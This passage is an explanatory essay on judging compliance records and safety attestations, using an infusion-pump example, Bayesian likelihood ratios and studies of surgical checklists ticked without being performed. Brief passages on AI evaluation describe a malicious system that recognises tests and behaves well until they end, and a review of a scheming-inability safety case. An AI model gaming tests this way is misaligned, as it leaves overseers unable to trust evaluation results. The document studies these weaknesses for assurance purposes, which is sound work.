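# When compliance records mislead about safety: how to judge an attestation that every check was done

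## What a compliance record is and why people rely on it

A compliance record is a document or log in which someone states that the required checks took place and that the system passed them. Hospitals, meat plants, refineries, software companies and developers of AI systems all keep such records and often offer them to customers and regulators as evidence of safety. For example, suppose a company is about to ship new software for an infusion pump, the bedside machine that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The release checklist has twenty lines, including "dose calculation tested", "low-battery alarm tested" and "known faults closed". Every line is ticked, dated and initialled, and the head of quality has signed a statement at the bottom that the list is accurate.

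The list is the compliance record. The statement at the bottom is an attestation, meaning a signed or formally submitted statement that the record is true. But a hospital deciding whether to buy the pump cares about substantive safety, meaning how unlikely the pump is to harm a patient in use, regardless of its paperwork.

Taken alone, the twenty ticks show only that somebody made them. Concluding that the pump is safe takes several more steps, and any of them can fail while the page looks the same.

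### The six links from "all checks passed" to "safe"

For a full set of passes to support the conclusion that a system is safe, six things must hold:

1. The required checks cover the hazards. If no line on the list concerns a nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0, the ticks give the hospital no information about that error.
2. Each check took place. A tester who has heard the alarm work forty times may tick the line the next time without draining the battery. A check that someone recorded as done, but did not do or did only in part, is an unperformed check.
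3. The check could have caught the fault. A tester who runs the dose calculation once, for an adult of 70 kilograms, will pass a program that gets infants' doses wrong. A check that an unsafe system would probably pass too is a shallow check.
4. Whoever reported the result did so truthfully. A tester might run the alarm test five times, see it fail twice, and write down the last run.
5. Someone dealt with the faults that the checks found. "Closed" can mean that an engineer repaired the fault. It can also mean that a manager relabelled it as acceptable.
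6. The system in use is still the one that the testers checked. If the company sends out an update a month later, the record describes a pump that no ward is using any more.

Gaming a check means shaping its result in order to pass, and it can break more than one of these links. A developer who learns which three flow rates the tester uses and tunes the program for them breaks link 3. A tester who keeps only the best of five runs breaks link 4.

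Because all six links have to hold at once, a reader can find each one plausible and still have only middling grounds for trusting the whole. If each link has a 95 per cent chance of holding, and the six are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 53 per cent. The links are surely not independent, since a company that is short of time will tend to skip checks and leave faults unrepaired in the same week. Such clustering would raise the joint figure somewhat.

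When a link is broken, the hospital can no longer use the record as a reason to think the dose calculation is correct. The calculation may still be correct even though nobody tested it, so the broken link does not make the pump dangerous.

Very little of this is visible on the checklist. Dates and initials give a little evidence about link 2, since twenty checks all recorded in the same minute would be a bad sign. For most of the rest, a reader needs evidence from outside the record or a fuller document, such as a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

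### Why people use records anyway

Counting accidents is a poor substitute for compliance records when the potential harm is serious, because serious accidents are rare. If one chemical plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 1-in-100 chance, the first has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second has about a 90 per cent chance. A regulator looking at a clean decade can hardly tell the two plants apart, and their accident counts will differ only after a catastrophe has happened.

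Small accidents happen often enough to count, and the "accident triangle" theory offers a reason to count them. It holds that minor injuries and near misses are directly related to major accidents, so a company that reduces the small events will also reduce the large ones. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators*, which gave an offshore regulator's view to a US Chemical Safety Board hearing, called the theory "largely discredited" for managing fatal accidents. On that view, it has no bearing on major-accident risk beyond indicating one limited aspect of how a company manages safety. For example, a refinery where very few workers sprain their ankles can still have a badly corroded pipe.

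Safety specialists separate lag indicators, which count harm after it has happened, from lead indicators, which track precautions against it, such as the share of relief valves tested on time. A tally of completed checks is a lead indicator. Interest in such measures grew after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, picks out two influential discussions, the Baker inquiry into that explosion and *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for managers who want better assurance that they have major hazards under control. Hopkins also warns that people invoke the distinction between lead and lag indicators more often than they make it clear.

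Rae and Provan (2019) offer another, less flattering explanation in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They distinguish "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the actual prevention of injury. They claim that evidence of the activity takes the place of evidence of prevention, because prevention is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate. They do not conclude that organisations should drop the activity. Without it, an organisation could not persuade outsiders that it was doing enough, and could not get on with its main business.

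Records are also quick to read and easy to share. Reading the pump checklist takes an hour, whereas repeating the twenty tests takes a laboratory, a pump and some weeks. A hospital or regulator may not have the access to repeat them at all. Bogen (2025) reports in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* that assessors with no ties to an AI developer have the most credibility, but often lack the technical access to verify what a model does, or even to confirm that the data they receive are accurate. The developer can still give them a document. A record also attaches a name and date to each claim, which matters if someone later has to answer for it. And a list can prompt the work itself, the way a surgical checklist prompts a team to confirm the patient's identity before the first cut.

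Governments have built regulatory regimes on this reasoning. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, and performance-based rules set a result the firm must reach. Management-based rules require the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, and often to document that it followed the plan. Prescribing equipment works tolerably well where plants are similar and their technology is stable. Setting targets works where the government can measure the harm, or a good proxy for it, at low cost. Where plants differ and the harm is hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, because the firm knows its own process better than any inspector does.

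Meat is their clearest example. US law has long required government inspectors to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known in the trade as "poke and sniff", but microbes are hard to detect that way. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of processing, picks the points where it can control a hazard, and sets a limit for each one. It also decides how often to check those limits and what to do when a reading breaches one, and it keeps extensive records throughout. The department's inspectors don't have to approve the plan beforehand, but they may read it and all the records. They may also take their own samples and measurements to check the records against the meat.

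Other rules of this kind require much less. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms that use large amounts to analyse their use, write a plan for reducing it, and have a state-authorised planner certify the plan. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the law does not require firms to follow their plans, and that the public cannot see the plans. Certification is therefore good evidence that a firm has written a plan, but not that it has carried it out.

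How well the approach works is less clear than the theory behind it. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash judge that such strategies can bring improvements and deserve more attention, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them. Regulators have the most reason to rely on plans and records where outcomes are hard to measure, but that is also where it is hardest to find out whether the records are related to the outcomes.

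### How records and safety come apart

The best-known critique of this reliance on checking is Michael Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1999). Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that political demands for accountability had loaded audits with expectations that don't fit well with what auditors can do. An auditor can rarely examine everything an organisation does, so the auditor examines its control system instead, and the organisation designs that system to be auditable. Both sides may act in good faith. The result is a ritual in the sense that it reassures people whether or not anyone has shown that it works. A summary of Power's research in the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, adds that easily auditable risks received more attention than difficult and complex ones. This threatens link 1, because the hazards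 missing from a checklist may well be the ones that are hard to write as checklist items.

Power wrote mainly about finance, medicine and the environment. In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?* (2012), Le Coze and Dupré extend the argument to plants that handle dangerous substances. They discuss the Macondo disaster of 2010, where gas escaped from a deep-water well and the equipment meant to contain it failed. Investigators afterwards described control screens, alarm handling, cost pressure, relations between contractors and weaknesses in the regulator. Le Coze and Dupré ask why companies do not have such good information beforehand, and they answer that audits examine the formal structure of a safety system and miss how the organisation actually runs. The comparison is a little hard on auditors, because investigators know the outcome, a bias that Le Coze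 and Dupré discuss at length. They also report a more favourable study of an audit scheme at a petrochemical company, by Chaplin and Hale, who found value in the scheme but thought it less likely to work in organisations that must constantly improvise.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for the general phenomenon of a safety activity providing assurance that nobody has grounds for. They find it in everyday safety work as well as in the history of accidents.

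Power's later position is milder than his reputation. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) asks why auditing keeps growing when so many people complain about it. Part of his answer is that people who repeatedly produce an audit trail come to treat the resulting account as the facts of performance, even when they know how much it leaves out. But he denies that auditing is inherently pathological. An organisation that has to account for a value such as safety may start to act on what was previously only a slogan. On this view, auditing involves a trade-off between damage and benefit.

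Goodhart's law describes a different mechanism, which doesn't require ritual. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original wording, which says that a pattern observed in data "will tend to collapse" when someone starts to use it for control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that such a pattern can be real and still depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

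Suppose that, while checklists are voluntary, 90 of every 100 safe products arrive with a complete one, against 30 of every 100 unsafe products. A complete checklist is then a useful sign of safety. If a regulator bans the sale of products without one and every company completes it, the likelihood ratio of a pass (the probability of a pass if the system is safe, divided by the probability of a pass if it is unsafe) falls from 3 to 1, even if no company lies. The rule can still make some unsafe products safe, if it leads a careless company to test its alarm for the first time and repair what it finds. Pressure to complete a check therefore destroys its value as a sign of safety much faster than its value as a way to find and fix faults.

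In organisational sociology, Bromley and Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of "decoupling". A policy–practice gap exists when an organisation adopts a rule and does not follow it. Westphal and Zajac's *Explaining institutional decoupling* studied large US corporations that adopted share buyback programmes under outside pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and found that some never carried them out. A means–ends gap exists when an organisation follows the rule but the rule does little for its purpose. For example, the carcass inspectors could poke and sniff every day, as the law required, and still miss the bacteria.

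In a compliance record, the policy–practice gap mostly concerns links 2, 4 and 5, where someone skipped a check, misreported it or left a fault unfixed. The means–ends gap concerns links 1 and 3, where everyone followed the rule but it required the wrong thing or too little. Link 6 can fail in either way, depending on whether a rule required a fresh check after the update.

Bromley and Powell argue that the means–ends gap is now the more common and consequential of the two, because outside pressure has pushed organisations to do what their policies promise. They expect this gap to make organisations more complex internally, keep them constantly reforming, and divert resources from their core goals. *Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) applies the distinction to strategic planning, using interviews with the leaders of 200 nonprofits around San Francisco. They say that organisations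 lacking the will or capacity may adopt a new practice only on paper, while others carry it out routinely, but its contribution to their main goals stays weak or unclear.

The two gaps need different remedies. Closer supervision can close a policy–practice gap, but with a means–ends gap it only gets people to follow the procedure more closely, when the check would not find the fault however well it was done.

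Loosely worded requirements make it easier to complete a check without achieving its purpose. Bogen observes that "red teaming", which broadly means probing a system for weaknesses, can mean an open search for unforeseen harms or a test of one particular line of attack. The meaning of "audit" is just as unsettled. A law that simply requires one or the other may produce what Bogen calls "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence". Precisely worded requirements can still miss harms. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools against a specific measure of bias. Bogen thinks the law is very good for comparing organisations but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination, and notes the continuing debate over whether the chosen measures reveal much at all. An employer can commission the audit the law requires and still use a tool that rejects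 applicants unfairly in ways the measure does not cover.

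## Working out how much a pass should count

Even a record with a weak link can help the hospital decide whether to buy the infusion pump. How much it helps depends on how often safe pumps pass and how often unsafe ones do.

The line "dose calculation tested" can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Before seeing any paperwork, the hospital thinks a new pump model of this kind has a 70 per cent chance of being safe. A safe model passes the dose test 98 per cent of the time, because occasionally one fails for a reason such as a loose cable. An unsafe model passes 20 per cent of the time. This is the false pass rate, the probability that the record shows a pass when the system is unsafe.

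Among 1,000 such models, 686 of the 700 safe ones would pass, and so would 60 of the 300 unsafe ones. Safe models would account for 686 of the 746 passes, or 92 per cent. So a pass on this test should raise the hospital's confidence that a model is safe from 70 to 92 per cent.

The general rule comes from the same arithmetic. The chance that a model is safe and passes is the chance that it is safe, multiplied by the chance that a safe model passes. The same goes for unsafe models. Dividing one by the other gives:

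odds of "safe" after a pass = odds of "safe" before × (chance that a safe model passes ÷ chance that an unsafe model passes)

This is Bayes' rule in odds form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives as posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio of a pass, here 0.98 ÷ 0.20, or 4.9. The hospital's prior odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33 to 1, so its posterior odds are about 11.4 to 1, which is again a probability of 92 per cent.

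If the dose test is instead so shallow that 90 per cent of unsafe models pass it, the ratio drops to 1.09. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe from 70 per cent to only 72 per cent.

Or suppose the company has the strong test, but half the time the tester skips it and ticks the line anyway. An unsafe model then always passes when the test is skipped and passes 20 per cent of the time when it is run, so the false pass rate is 60 per cent. Safe models also pass slightly more often, 99 per cent of the time, but this hardly matters. A pass now raises the hospital's confidence that the model is safe to 79 per cent. That is well below the 92 per cent it would reach if the strong test were always run, but still higher than it would reach with the shallow test, even if the tester ran that one every time.

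A false pass rate of 20 per cent means that 20 per cent of unsafe pumps pass, not that a pump with a pass has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. In the example, that chance is 8 per cent. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy. Here it overstates the risk, but it can also understate it. If only 10 per cent of new models were safe to begin with, a pump that passed the strong test would have a 65 per cent chance of being unsafe.

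### Would the record read the same if the pump were unsafe?

That question expresses the false pass rate in words, and a reader can ask it of any record without doing a calculation. Philosophers of law ask a very similar question about evidence in court. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, call a belief "sensitive" when the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false.

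The main example is a bus that causes harm. If a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says it was a Blue Bus Company bus, a court will accept the testimony. If there is no witness, but the company owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area, a court will typically refuse to find against it. The probability is the same in both cases, but if the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, while the company's market share would not have changed.

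The pump example contains both sorts of evidence. The hospital's starting figure of 70 per cent is like the market share, since it would be 70 per cent whether or not this particular pump were safe. A pass on the strong test is more like the witness. With the shallow test, the pass drifts back towards being market-share evidence, because nine unsafe pumps in ten would have produced the same tick. (In medical testing, "sensitivity" has a separate, numerical meaning: the share of real cases that a test detects. For the strong dose test that would be 80 per cent of unsafe models.)

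Pardo (2018), in *Safety vs. Sensitivity*, argues that sensitivity has little effect on the value of legal evidence, and that courts should care more about how easily a finding could be wrong. In their reply, *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre discuss a case from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. Someone drops a rubbish bag down a chute and believes it has reached the basement. The belief is insensitive, because they would still hold it if the bag had snagged on the way. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable, because bags hardly ever snag. Enoch and Spectre accept that such cases exist and claim only that sensitivity is very often relevant.

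Bayes' rule can account for the rubbish bag, because the confidence reasonably comes from the starting odds. Likewise, a hospital can trust a pump from a product line in which 99 per cent of models have turned out safe, even if the checklist is worthless, but it shouldn't give the checklist any credit for that trust.

Enoch and colleagues care about sensitivity because of its effect on incentives, and don't think courts should value it for its own sake. The law gives people little reason to behave well if it would treat them the same either way. The same applies to the pump. Making an unsafe model safe raises its chance of passing the strong test from 20 to 98 per cent, but its chance of passing the shallow test only rises from 90 to 98 per cent. A company that only wants to pass therefore has much less reason to pay for the repair under the shallow test.

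### Why twenty passes may be worth no more than one

Suppose that all twenty checks on the release checklist are as shallow as the poor dose test, which safe models pass 98 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 90 per cent. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.09. If the checks err independently, so that a fault missed by one is no more likely to be missed by the next, the ratios multiply. Twenty passes give a combined ratio of about 5.5, which raises the hospital's confidence that the model is safe to 93 per cent, as much as one strong check would.

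But if the company ran all twenty checks on the same simulator, which either exposes the fault or hides it, they will all give the same result. An unsafe model then passes all twenty 90 per cent of the time, exactly as often as it would pass one, so the other nineteen passes add nothing and the hospital's estimate stays at 72 per cent. The record looks the same as it would if the checks had been independent.

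Courts have made this mistake. In a Los Angeles robbery trial in the 1960s, the prosecution multiplied the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, blond hair, a ponytail, an interracial couple in a car and a yellow convertible to get 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards are more likely to have moustaches, so the frequencies could not simply be multiplied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs this case with the British case of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons died. A paediatrician squared a 1-in-8,543 chance of sudden infant death to get 1 in 73 million, although genes or surroundings could have put both children at risk. A jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

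People seem to make this error naturally. In experiments for *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people double-count information from correlated sources, so their beliefs swing too far. This probably explains much of why a long checklist feels like stronger evidence than it is, though the experiments were not about checklists.

Some of the best measurements of how correlated real checks are come from AI, where developers often have one language model grade another's answers and treat agreement among several graders as stronger evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often ten such graders were wrong on the same items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, which makes the ten graders equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones by the standard formula, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).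 Errors were correlated even between graders from different companies. Three leading models from three providers were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a similar result with nine models from seven families. Together, the nine models' votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent graders of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

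If the pump's twenty checks had a correlation of 0.21, the same formula would count them as about four independent checks, and the hospital would end up near 77 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes how much an average varies and is not strictly valid in Bayes' rule.

Strong checks have a related limit. Twenty independent passes on tests as good as the strong dose test would put the odds of "safe" above a hundred trillion to one. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody filled in the whole page without testing anything, the hospital can be only about 97 per cent confident, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the testing happened.

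Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found in *Too good to be true* that unanimous agreement can weaken the conclusion it appears to support. They modelled a police line-up in which witnesses identify a guilty suspect about half the time. If the line-up is biased, they identify the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start even and the chance of bias is 1 per cent, no number of unanimous witnesses raises the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. Past a certain point, each extra identification mostly suggests that the line-up was biased.

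A similar weakness affects a simple argument for trusting an AI system that has passed many tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) presents this argument in order to criticise it. Suppose a malicious system would give itself away on 1 per cent of tests, independently each time. If the odds that the system is malicious start out even, about a thousand clean tests reduce them to less than 1 in 20,000. But if the system can recognise a test and behave well until it is over, it can use the same strategy to pass all thousand, so the results are not independent.

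### What a recorded failure adds

If the pump record shows a failure instead, the same rule applies, with the chances of failing in place of the chances of passing.

| Dose test | Chance the pump is safe after a pass | Chance the pump is safe after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, always run | 92% | 6% |
| Strong, skipped and ticked half the time | 79% | 6% |
| Shallow, always run | 72% | 32% |

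With the shallow test, a pass raises the hospital's confidence that a pump is safe by 2 percentage points, while a failure lowers it by 38. A pass has little effect because nearly every pump passes, whether or not it is safe. Failures are rare, and an unsafe pump is five times as likely to fail as a safe one.

Skipping the strong test makes a pass much weaker evidence but leaves a failure as informative as before. The tester in the example records skipped tests as "passed", never as "failed", so every recorded failure comes from a real test.

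Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) uses this form to combine signals about whether an AI agent has succeeded at its task. On that scale, a shallow pass adds about 0.09 and a shallow failure subtracts about 1.6. One failure therefore cancels nineteen passes, even if all twenty checks are independent, so a summary that reads "95 per cent of checks passed" would leave the hospital's confidence almost unchanged.

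A failure is not always more informative than a pass, though. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test that sends an AI model 520 harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. Suppose we want to know whether the model gives such answers to 1 in 1,000 requests or 1 in 2,000. Getting no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the lower rate by only 1.3, while getting one multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.5. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, getting no harmful answers multiplies the odds of the lower rate by nearly 14. Even a run with one harmful answer then favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to give about five.

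### Where the numbers could come from

An obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. The hospital has no table of false pass rates for dose tests, and 70 per cent was a guess.

Experienced reviewers have taken this objection seriously. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims. For each body of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely to appear if the claim was true than if it was false. They reported the results in five grades, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", rather than as numbers, because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its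 outputs "not directly useful".

They were probably right to avoid decimals, but rough bounds are still useful. A safe pump can't pass more than 100 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 1 divided by the false pass rate. If the hospital is sure only that at least half of unsafe pumps would get the tick, the tick can at most double the odds that a pump is safe, which would raise a probability of 70 per cent to about 82 per cent.

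Bounds are also enough to rank records. Suppose the hospital puts the false pass rate of one company's test between 10 and 30 per cent, and that of a rival's between 70 and 95. With everything else as before, a pass means an 88 to 96 per cent chance that the first company's pump is safe, and a 71 to 77 per cent chance for the rival's. The ranges are wide but don't overlap, and the first company's pump would rank higher whatever starting figure the two pumps shared.

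How much evidence is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Under a rule that Kaur sets out, a hospital that thinks buying an unsafe pump is 100 times as bad as turning down a safe one should want odds of at least 100 to 1 that the pump is safe before buying it. If the hospital starts out 70 per cent confident that the pump is safe, it needs a likelihood ratio of about 43 to reach those odds. A pass on one strong test gives 4.9, and passes on three independent ones give about 118.

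Someone with access can also measure the false pass rate. One method is a back-check, an independent repeat of a sample of checks, which researchers have used on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. If a laboratory retests a random sample of pump models and finds 40 unsafe ones, 36 of which passed originally, the false pass rate is about 90 per cent, with some sampling error because the sample is so small. The sample has to include models that failed the first time, because retesting only those that passed would measure the share of passes that are wrong, which is a useful but different number.

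The other method is to put in a known fault and see whether the check finds it. For AI, Kaur recommends running the test on a reference model that is known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur says developers routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. Developers would also need to know how often the test flags an acceptable model, because a test that flags 90 per cent of both dangerous and acceptable models provides no evidence. And if the model under review behaves differently when it detects a test, the catch rate measured on the reference model will be too high.

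## Finding out whether the recorded check took place

The pump tester who skips half the dose tests and ticks the line anyway is a made-up example, but some of the best real figures for this habit come from surgery. Researchers have watched operations, in person or on video, and compared what the team did with what the staff recorded.

### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. It has 19 items, and staff go through them aloud at three points in an operation:

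- Sign-in comes before the anaesthetic. A nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the part of the body and the patient's consent. They also go over allergies, breathing risks and likely blood loss, and make sure that the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, is on and working.
- Time-out comes just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, site and procedure again. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses say what concerns them about the case, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
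- Sign-out, or the debrief, comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms aloud that the count of needles, sponges and instruments is complete and that any specimen has the right label. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

Talking through the checklist is a large part of its purpose. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon who helped found the field of patient safety, says in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the checklist should make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. If only the surgeon knows which kidney is being removed, nobody else can catch a mistake.

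The checklist became famous because of a pilot in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) compared 3,733 patients treated before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share with complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

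The pilot's researchers tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2 per cent before the checklist to 56.7 per cent afterwards. More than two in five patients therefore still missed at least one measure, even though deaths had roughly halved.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. At one hospital in a high-income country, about 94 per cent of patients got all six measures both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. Better teamwork, which the study did not measure, could explain that. So could chance, or the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to work better when they know someone is studying them. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room did not change the overall result, but every team knew about the study.

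Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks, before these questions were settled, and other health systems soon required the checklist too. Hospitals then needed a way to show that they were using it.

### What observers saw and what staff recorded

At a Copenhagen hospital, a nurse ticks off each item of the surgical safety checklist in the patient's electronic record. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared those ticks with video and sound from 45 gynaecological operations in one theatre. The hospital's version has 28 items. On average, the records showed 89 per cent of them as done, while the researchers could confirm 47 per cent on the recordings.

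The gap was very uneven across items:

| Item | Operations in which the recording confirmed it | Operations in which the nurse ticked it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at sign-in | 45 | 39 |
| Part of the body, at sign-in | 21 | 45 |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 5 | 31 |
| Pulse oximeter working | 1 | 36 |
| Team introductions | 3 | 43 |
| Needle, instrument and sponge count, at sign-out | 15 | 42 |

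Some of this gap arises because the researchers credited an item only if someone said it aloud during the right phase. Staff checked the pulse oximeter but almost never mentioned it. They counted the sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. The 47 per cent therefore understates how much safety work the teams did, although an early count can miss a sponge used afterwards.

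Missing team introductions are harder to explain away, because introductions have to be spoken aloud. The published agreement figures imply that the nurse ticked this item in all three operations where the recording confirmed it, and in 40 of the 42 where it did not. As evidence that the introductions took place on time, the tick therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. The ratio for the part of the body is exactly 1, because the nurse ticked that item every time, whether or not anyone had said it. Nurses also failed to tick six identity checks that did take place, so the records were inaccurate through carelessness as well as overstatement.

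*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 212 blood-vessel procedures at a Belgian centre. Teams reported completing 95.5 per cent of time-out items, but video showed they had completed 46.8 per cent. More experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out.

Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021) report the widest gap between recorded and observed compliance in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*. Their hospital's paperwork showed 100 per cent compliance, but when they watched operations they found 3.5 per cent. They then replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, coached staff and kept observing, and observed compliance rose to 63 per cent.

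If a team completes each of 19 items 84 per cent of the time, independently, it will complete the whole list in fewer than 4 per cent of operations. A figure as low as 3.5 per cent can therefore occur even if teams didn't ignore the checklist. Anyone comparing compliance rates should find out whether each rate refers to items or whole checklists.

Recorded checks do often take place. *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* used video from 7,243 operations at seven North American centres and found a time-out in 98.4 per cent of them, but a debrief in only 62.3 per cent. The gap was wider in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013), which covered 294 observed operations in five British hospitals. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4 per cent and a sign-out in 8.8 per cent. A time-out can also work as intended. Observers in *Prospective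 Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* found high compliance at one hospital and saw staff stop ten time-outs because of a safety concern.

"Checklist completed" is much better evidence of a time-out than of a sign-out. By the end of an operation, some of the team have left and the rest are getting ready for the next patient.

### How nurses came to tick the boxes in advance

*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (Facey, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) is the best source for explaining the gap, which counting alone can't do. Between 2017 and 2019, the researchers watched 51 operations at a large Toronto teaching hospital, over 185 hours, and asked nurses about their record-keeping as they did it. They disguised the names of the hospital and its staff.

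The provincial health ministry wanted one number from the hospital, the percentage of operations in which the team had performed the checklist. The ministry considered that number when deciding funding, and nobody audited it.

The hospital got the number from a form in each patient's electronic record, which was separate from the checklist itself. The number therefore depended on whether someone had filled in the form, whether or not the team had performed the checklist. This was the job of the circulating nurse, who moves around the theatre fetching supplies and keeping records. Hospital policy and professional standards required the nurse to tick an item only after seeing the team do it.

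The form highlighted the "yes" fields in red. Nurses could select "no", but most did not see that as a real option. One wrote in a survey that the chart could not be completed without a "yes", even when the team had skipped part of the checklist.

Leaving a box blank only postponed the problem. The hospital's system flagged the blank as a charting error, sometimes three weeks later, and sent it to the nurse who had finished the chart, who might not have been in the room for that step. One nurse, whom the researchers call Emily, said that by then you won't remember what happened, so "you'll always say 'yes'". She said asking the surgeon wouldn't help, because the surgeon would say that of course the team had done it.

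The layout of the form made things worse. To record the debrief on time, the nurse had to go back to an earlier page of the chart at the end of the operation, while everyone was clearing up, and often hours after a different nurse had recorded the first two phases. Nurses worried that they would forget to do this.

The nurses also had little power over the checks they were recording. Surgeons generally led the checklist, and some staff described surgeons who were rude or hostile to nurses. In 51 operations, the researchers never saw a surgeon pause to make sure the nurse could keep track. Yet a missing tick counted as the nurse's failure and could lead to a visit from the manager.

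The easiest solution was to tick every box in advance. When a researcher asked a nurse called Amelia about the checklist, she opened the form and every box was already ticked, although the team was still putting the patient to sleep. Amelia said the hospital had a "one hundred percent goal" for accurate charts. Nurses agreed that the teams never did debriefs, and the observers rarely saw one, but the debrief boxes were ticked on every screen the observers looked at.

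At each step, a busy nurse had a sensible reason to tick early, and the hospital then added up the ticks and reported them as operations with a completed checklist. Nobody had to intend to deceive the ministry for this to happen. The study shows how a hospital can report near-perfect figures even when staff don't always follow the checklist properly. It covers one hospital, mostly from the nurses' point of view, and doesn't give a rate for advance ticking, so it cannot show how common the practice is elsewhere.

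Facey and colleagues suggest giving each phase of the checklist its own page in the record, to match when the phase happens. They also suggest dropping both the requirement to chart the checklist and the mandatory reporting. Dropping these requirements would remove the pressure to tick boxes falsely, but the ministry would then need another way to find out what happens in operating theatres.

### Ontario's 98 per cent

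Nancy Baxter, who worked on the Toronto study, had earlier helped lead a much larger study of whether the checklist saved lives across Ontario. The province's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly on their use of the checklist from July 2010. The hospitals reported 92 per cent compliance for the three months before July, and never less than 98 per cent afterwards.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared results at 101 hospitals before and after each one adopted the checklist. They used two three-month windows, one ending three months before adoption and the other starting three months after it. Each window covered more than 100,000 operations. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant.

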